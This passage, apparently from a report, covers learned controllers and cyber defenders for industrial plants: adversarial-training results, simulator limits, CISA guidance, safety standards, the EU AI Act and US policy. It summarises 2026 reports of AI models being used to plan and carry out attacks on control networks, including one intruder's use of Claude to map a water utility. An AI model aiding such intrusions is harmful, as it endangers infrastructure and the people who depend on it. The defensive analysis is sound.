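Pan, Lee and colleagues had earlier studied attacks on the grid itself in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021). They trained an attacker to disconnect lines, at most once every 50 steps, against agents that had won competitions for running simulated power grids. The table shows how many five-minute steps one winning agent lasted before a blackout, out of a maximum of 864.

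| Attacker used in training | No attack | Random disconnections | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 24 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 333 |

Random disconnections harmed the original agent nearly as much as the learned attacker did, so most of its collapse came simply from losing lines. Training against random disconnections did not prepare the agent for the learned attacker. Training against the learned attacker helped with both, but the agent still lasted only about 28 of a possible 72 hours.

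An attacker trained only against this agent also cut a rival agent's survival from 451 steps to 98, so hiding a controller's code would not protect it. The rival was much weaker than the winner on a grid with no attacker, but it survived longer under the same attack. A competition without an attacker would therefore have picked the more fragile controller.

In both studies, adversarial training also improved results when nobody was attacking, so robustness seems not to have worsened normal performance. This is consistent with the two-route game, where the original defender could only lose by changing because it already played perfectly against the expected attacker. The grid agents were still far from perfect, and the attacks gave them practice in difficult conditions that ordinary training rarely produced. Chung and Zhang's ordinary agent was especially easy to improve because it had hundreds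 of violations on true readings. In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025), grid agents that trained with an opponent earned lower rewards during training, though their results varied less.

Zero violations with readings up to 10% wrong do not show that an agent is safe when readings are 15% wrong, and an intruder who can falsify a reading may exceed the limit the engineers chose. A barrier condition that uses the same falsified reading fails along with the agent. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found in its own experiments on a small grid that agents still struggled when an opponent was present.

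### Learned attackers and the limits of a simulator

Researchers in ARCD, the British defence programme behind the ship project, found that their defenders overfitted to hard-coded attackers, whose scripts also needed rewriting whenever the network changed. The telecoms company BT therefore trained an attacking agent in its own simulator. Its offensive security team suggested strategies, such as reaching a target quickly or staying hidden, and the researchers turned these into reward functions. On networks of ten machines, the agent learned to find and break into its assigned target. The next step was to train attackers and defenders together. ARCD (2025) lists a learned attacker for near-term use with the UK's Defence Cyber Range.

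BAE Systems, another contractor, worked directly on exploitability. Its method builds a weighted mixture of several defenders to minimise what an attacker can gain, much as the 10/14 policy does with two routes.

The main objection to all this work is that a simulated attacker can explore only what the simulator contains. Early versions of BT's agent had three kinds of action: discovering the network, discovering systems and breaking in. No amount of training would have let them bribe a contractor or exploit a controller fault that the simulator did not model. In the CAGE 2 retraining study, the researchers likewise had to supply the new attacker actions themselves.

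Suppose the plant in the two-route game has a route C that its designers forgot, where an unguarded attack causes a loss of 6. The mixed policy never guards C, so an intruder who finds it causes that loss every time. The policy's exploitability in the simulator is still zero because the simulator doesn't include C. If the designers had known about C, a different mixture could have held the loss to 3.87.

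Attackers trained in simulation can also be weaker than real ones. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) reports that they often learn policies that fail when the network changes. The study tests them by changing only the network's addresses, which a human intruder would adapt to easily. Beating such an attacker may therefore be weak evidence that a defender can stop a real one.

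The objection is correct, but it applies more strongly to the network than to the process. Engineers can list most of the dangerous pressures, temperatures and levels in a plant, but not every way into its network. A separate high-pressure trip works the same way whichever route an intruder took. Learned attackers are still useful for finding weaknesses, but their failure to find any does not prove that there are none.

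### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

Attackers in 2026 can use language models, whose knowledge of industrial equipment comes from outside any simulator. The consultancy Booz Allen tested such attacks in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. The models found their way around unfamiliar systems, adapted when something blocked them and moved physical equipment. From a compromise at the network's edge, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

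The security company Frenos tested planning alone. It gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps towards an objective, with 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Among open-weight models, which anybody can download, the strongest foreign one succeeded 36.2% of the time and the strongest American one 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models, and it did not test whether they could carry out their plans. But the company used a fairly simple set-up, and its co-founder thinks that better tools would have raised the scores. Both companies sell security services and so benefit from alarming results, although their tests support the same conclusion.

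Work on real controllers goes less smoothly. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Forescout used AI to adapt an existing attack from one PLC model to another, and that the experiment left the device unusable. That outcome would still suit an attacker who wants to stop a plant rather than control it unnoticed, and the owner would have to replace the controller.

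In August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers exposed to the internet (Infosecurity Magazine, *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, 2026). *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) describes an intrusion in January at a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. The security company Dragos found that the intruder, already inside the office network, used Anthropic's Claude to investigate the network, and that Claude identified an industrial gateway and a platform for managing the control system. Specialists told Alspach that most attacks on OT still rely on exposed equipment, weak passwords and poorly separated networks, and that AI mainly lets attackers attempt more of these attacks, faster.

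Speed is the most obvious problem for a defender trained on older behaviour. Mern and colleagues' simulated attacker could take months to prepare, and their defending agent acted once an hour. An intruder as fast as the models in Booz Allen's laboratory could reach the control network before that agent made its second decision. An agent using Le and Stadler's half-minute steps would have time for about 32 decisions before the intruder got there.

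Attackers may also raise fewer alerts than before. A security specialist told Sabin that AI agents can already explore a network without necessarily setting off alarms. A filter like Mern and colleagues' learns how often an infected machine raises an alert. If a new attacker raised alerts a tenth as often, it would stay unnoticed about ten times as long, and the filter would wrongly count the lack of alerts as evidence that the machine was clean.

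When expertise is easier to obtain, different targets also become worth attacking. Perhaps the attacker in the two-route game used A 90% of the time because B led to a rare controller that would take months to understand. If the attacker counted that effort as a loss of 5 and the damage as a gain of only 4, B was not worth using, and a defender that always guarded A had an excellent record. If AI reduces the effort to 0.5, B becomes attractive, and the defender's past record no longer predicts how well it will perform.

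The natural response is to retrain often, but each new policy needs testing before anyone lets it isolate a controller, and its safety record starts from zero, as at Yokkaichi. But an owner who retrains only every two years may be relying on a policy trained before attackers changed their methods.

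## What governments and standards ask of AI in industrial control

Owners mostly decide for themselves how often to retrain a policy and who tests it before it goes live. The most detailed government advice on these decisions is the guidance that CISA and eight other agencies published on 3 December 2025. The agencies come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance is voluntary and covers machine learning, including reinforcement learning, as well as language models and AI agents.

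BP, several Australian infrastructure operators and five technology companies (Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks) contributed to the guidance. All five technology companies sell security products, so they benefit if plants monitor AI systems more closely. However, much of the guidance tells owners to demand more from vendors, so it does more than promote their products.

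### Four principles

Under the first principle, "Understand AI", owners should check that the developer designed the system securely, agree on who is responsible for it at each stage, and train staff to question its output. For example, an operator might check an AI's diagnosis of a machine against a separate temperature sensor or listen to the machine.

The second principle is about whether to use AI at all. CISA advises owners to consider first whether an established method would meet their needs. NSA (2025), one of the partner agencies, says more bluntly in its announcement that owners should integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. This advice would have favoured the fixed rules on the Darmstadt heating network, where they outperformed the agent. Owners who buy AI should require vendors to disclose what AI their products contain and to let plant operators switch it off.

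To illustrate such an assessment, CISA describes a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Its targets are 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and the stated risk is that the owner replaces equipment too early. This is an easy case because the system only gives advice, so the example offers little help to an owner deciding whether to let a reinforcement learning policy set the valves on a column like the one at Yokkaichi.

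The third principle covers governance and testing. Tests should begin on dedicated test equipment, move to more realistic systems with real hardware, and only then move to production. CISA acknowledges that international AI standards are mostly written for office IT, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure.

The fourth principle, on oversight and failsafe mechanisms, contains most of the advice that matters for a system acting by itself. It begins with the statement that "humans are responsible for functional safety".

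### A defender outside the network it defends

CISA expects predictive models at Purdue levels 0 to 3, near the process, and language models at levels 4 and 5, on the business networks. It also lists "autonomous defense for both OT and IT systems" at levels 4 and 5. The defender that Mern and colleagues trained has to reset PLCs and re-image operator stations, which are at levels 1 and 2. A defender on the business network would therefore need a path down through the plant's firewalls.

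That conflicts with CISA's preference for designs in which the plant pushes data out to an AI system that has no standing access to the OT network. Such designs work well for maintenance forecasts, because an intruder who captures the forecasting computer still cannot reach the PLCs. But an AI defender that can only receive data cannot isolate anything, and a process controller on the business network could not move a valve.

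An owner could instead put either system inside the control network. This would remove the problem of the outside connection, but the computer would still be an attractive target for an intruder. The agencies prefer the one-way design but don't require it, so neither arrangement breaks their advice. They don't explain how to secure a system that has to send commands.

### Drift, false alarms and lost skills

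CISA lists ten risks and their possible effects on a plant. Four have clear parallels in systems that engineers have built or tested.

| Risk | Effects the agencies list | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drift: conditions move away from the training data | Lost productivity, lower safety and availability | Ageing equipment at Darmstadt |
| Poor explainability | Slower recovery, harder troubleshooting | Yokkaichi operators phoning about valve moves they had not expected |
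| False alarms | Needless downtime, distracted operators | Clean nodes raising alarms on the simulated ship |
| Loss of operator skill | Staff who miss what the AI misses or cannot run the plant without it | Recruits at Yokkaichi who may hardly have set the two valves by hand |

The agencies do not rank the risks or estimate how likely they are. For drift, they recommend setting safe operating bounds and watching for departures from them. For explainability, they suggest trying tools that show why a model made a decision, but say it is an open question whether these tools are good enough for OT.

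Their advice on false alarms is more specific. Owners should compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose a defender watches 33 computers and wrongly flags each one in one hour out of 1,000, which produces about 289 false alarms a year. If there is one real intrusion a year and the defender always catches it, only one alarm in 290 is real. A defender that isolated a machine at every alarm would cause 289 needless isolations to stop one intruder, even with an error rate of only 0.1%.

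In the same list, CISA also warns about reliability. It says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, and that other kinds of AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently.

### What a system that acts by itself needs

CISA advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, because problems can grow before operators notice them. If AI changes the control logic, owners should add points where a person can intervene, using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors. Every process that AI runs should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before the process switches back.

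Owners should also log the AI system's inputs and outputs under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its commands from those of a person or another machine. Plans for emergencies and cyber incidents should cover the ways the AI can fail and explain how to bypass or replace it.

The agencies leave the owner to decide how long a trial should last, how many failures are acceptable and which decisions are critical enough to need approval. This is understandable in guidance meant for facilities as different as dams and bakeries, but two owners could follow it and end up with very different levels of protection.

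Human approval also becomes impractical as decisions get faster. A controller that moves valves every 15 minutes makes 96 decisions a day. An operator could approve them all, but would then be doing much of the work the agent was meant to take over. A defender that acts every half-minute makes 2,880 decisions a day, which nobody could review properly. In the Booz Allen tests, AI models reached the control network in just over 16 minutes, so a ten-minute wait for approval could leave too little time to stop an attack. A sensible compromise would be to let the defender block single connections on its own but require approval before it isolates a controller or an operator station.

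### Two systems measured against the guidance

Neither team was trying to follow the guidance. The Yokkaichi controller went into service almost four years before the guidance appeared, and Mern and colleagues built their defender for research. The comparison shows how much of the advice each system would already satisfy.

| Recommendation | Controller at Yokkaichi | Defender by Mern and colleagues |
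|---|---|---|
| Consider established methods | Staff had tried to automate the valves and failed | A playbook scored almost as well as the agent |
| Keep a human in the loop | Operators approved settings for six months; they now supervise and can switch the agent off | Nobody approves its actions |
| Be able to return to older methods | Operators set the valves by hand | A playbook could take over, but the team did not test a handover |
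| Set thresholds for that return | Fixed limits on commands, but no published threshold for switching the agent off | None |
| Test on realistic equipment | Simulator, plant data, then advice on the real column | Simulation only |
| Compare false alarms with real events | Hardly applies | The agent pays a penalty for each action, but the results do not count needless ones |

The controller satisfies most of the advice. The defender would need a good deal more work, as one would expect of a prototype.

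A plant could follow every CISA recommendation and still have important gaps, because CISA gives no advice on reward functions. The plant could use either of Mern and colleagues' two sets of penalties and still comply, even though the defender intervenes far more often under one set than the other. The owner could fill this gap by asking the vendor for the full list of rewards and penalties and having a process engineer check it.

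The agencies also do not say which machines a defender may isolate, or whether this should change while a furnace is starting up. They treat downtime mainly as a result of false alarms, and do not discuss a defender that leaves operators unable to see a process that is still running.

The agencies recommend updating models regularly and validating each update in simulation, but they don't explain how to tell whether the simulator is accurate. The Darmstadt agent did well in a simulator that its engineers had calibrated against the real network. The agencies also don't say how much of an old policy's safety record an owner may count toward its replacement. The answer determines whether the Yokkaichi plant has years of evidence for its controller or only a few months.

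### Functional safety standards and learned software

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission already set numerical limits on dangerous failures. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Regulators in several countries treat both as good practice, though neither is a law. Independent assessors certify equipment against IEC 61508.

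A learned component inside a safety function would have to meet the limits for its safety integrity level (SIL). Its developers would also have to show that they had prevented design faults, normally by writing down each requirement and tracing it through the design to a test. An assessor can follow that trace for a conventional trip, but no single part of a neural network corresponds to a given requirement.

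The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI only briefly, listing it as a technique for correcting faults and marking it "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. Developers can still use it if they justify the choice to an assessor, and the entry does not address learned controllers. A newer technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), discusses how to use AI in and around safety functions, but assessors cannot certify against it.

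IEC 61511 sets much lighter requirements for a learned controller outside the safety function. It treats the controller as part of the ordinary control system, which needs no SIL certificate. However, the owner may not assume that ordinary controls cause dangerous situations less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years, and must make the separate safety system good enough to handle those situations.

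For the Yokkaichi column, the choice of rate determines how good the trip must be:

| Assumed rate of dangerous situations | Trip may fail at most | Grade needed |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 11 years, the best the standard allows | Once in about 880 demands | SIL 2 |
| Once in 16 months, the worst that four clean years leave plausible | Once in about 7,500 demands | SIL 3 |

Both rows use the target of one fatal accident in 10,000 years and ignore other barriers. Engineers often assume a rate close to the one in the first row for a conventional control loop. If they assumed that rate for a learned controller, whose record does not yet demonstrate such reliability, they might install a trip that is too weak.

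IEC 61511 also requires owners to compare how often the safety system has to act (the demand rate) with the rate they assumed. If an owner assumed one demand in 11 years, the chance of two independent demands in one year would be below 0.4%, so two would be a strong sign that the assumption was wrong. This check may be the most useful existing rule for reinforcement learning because it works however opaque the policy is, but it detects a poor controller only after the controller has put the plant in danger.

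The standards give less guidance on network defenders. IEC 61511 requires that the safety system undergo a security risk assessment and that other equipment be unable to compromise it. Allowing a defender to reset a safety controller would be hard to reconcile with that. But the standard offers little guidance on when a defender may isolate ordinary controllers and operator stations.

### The EU AI Act

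The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply in December 2026. High-risk systems include AI safety components in critical infrastructure whose failure could endanger people's lives or health, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Act's list covers road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Providers of such systems will have to manage risks, document the design, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

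An amendment postponed these duties. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The new dates below come from a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| AI in listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
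| AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". Under Recital 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for performance optimisation or automation do not count.

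Most learned process controllers would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules. DeepThermal advises power stations, which are listed as critical infrastructure, but its purpose is to burn coal efficiently. Programs that defend networks would probably fall outside too, because a recital in the original 2024 Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. This exclusion makes sense for programs that only report intruders, but is harder to justify for programs that can disconnect a waterworks' controls.

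A reasonable case for the narrower definition is that engineers rely on the separate safety system to prevent accidents, so lawmakers can concentrate on AI that is part of it. However, the definition depends on the purpose the provider declares. A company that sold an AI cooling agent both to save energy and to keep servers from overheating might take on high-risk duties, while a rival that advertised only the energy savings would avoid them, even though either agent could let the servers overheat.

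In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing as officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, object to a related change. They point out that the amendment removes machinery from the high-risk rules that apply directly, and gives the European Commission until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to a separate machinery law. Manufacturers can follow technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

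### Defend with AI, or monitor first?

In the United States, the debate is about what plants should install, and companies that sell the equipment are prominent on both sides. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026 by the Operational Technology (OT) Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and calls for stronger basic security, AI-enabled defences in OT and greater resilience during disruptions. Security and automation companies, including Claroty, Nozomi Networks and Honeywell, founded the coalition in 2022 and could profit from such a policy.

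The coalition argues that attackers who use AI can find and exploit weaknesses faster than traditional defences respond. But its report also cites a survey that shows how much harm a defender's mistakes could do, according to The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. The training body SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep producing safely by hand for more than 48 hours without the central control system. Only 15% said yes, 34% said partially and 40% did not know, as Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*.

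Security chiefs were far more confident. Every one who answered expected the plant to keep running if attackers took over the office network, and 62% expected to manage temporarily on manual controls, but only 14% reported routine technical checks of this. SANS warns that its sample of leaders was smaller than the main survey's, and the two groups answered different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive. Claroty, one of the coalition's founders, sponsored the survey, according to its *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026), so it has an interest in that evidence too.

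The 15% figure matters more for a learned defender than for a learned process controller. When the agent at Darmstadt stops, the old rules in the PLC take over and the rest of the control system keeps working. But a defender that isolates a plant's distributed control system creates almost exactly the situation described in the survey question.

An attacker can create the same situation, so this does not settle the argument against AI defenders. A plant that cannot run by hand loses more from both a needless isolation (*S*) and a successful attack (*H*). If both losses double, the threshold *S*/*H* at which the defender should act stays the same, but every mistake does twice the damage, so the quality of the defender matters more. Practising manual operation reduces both losses, whichever defender the owner buys.

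Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that plants should be able to see what is happening on their networks before they add more AI. He says boards and investors are pushing AI into control loops faster than engineers can test it. Many plants already cannot work out the cause of an incident, and Lee expects autonomous decisions to make this harder. He also asks what an owner would do if an AI vendor disappeared overnight. In the SANS survey, 58% of respondents said they would be down within a year if they lost their main automation vendor, and only 10% said they could carry on indefinitely.

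Lee recommends network monitoring, which his company, Dragos, sells. His main figure comes from Dragos, which reports that organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. Monitoring probably accounts for part of the difference, but companies that can afford it are also likely to have more security staff and better-rehearsed plans.

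Lee's order of priorities is still right for a learned defender, because an agent can only respond to what its sensors detect. On the simulated warship, the defenders rarely won when most alerts were missing. Few plants could supply good data today. A SANS instructor cites the institute's 2025 survey, in which only about one in eight organisations had full visibility of their OT networks. Monitoring is also the safer first purchase, because a false alarm sent to a person wastes some time but doesn't disconnect anything.

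The two positions overlap, because the coalition also wants stronger basic security and Lee does not oppose AI. John Strand, who owns a security testing company, doubts that either kind of advice will reach the oldest plants. He told The IT Nerd that the coalition's recommendations are good but 15 or 20 years late, and that some old systems cannot be separated from the rest of the network without disrupting operations. Such a plant would also struggle to use a defender that mainly responds by isolating machines.

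In October 2026 the coalition urged CISA to set binding security standards for OT that federal agencies own, according to *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026). Those agencies use more than 8,000 buildings, with their own heating, power and water systems. The standards would not bind the private companies and local utilities that run most American refineries, pipelines and waterworks.
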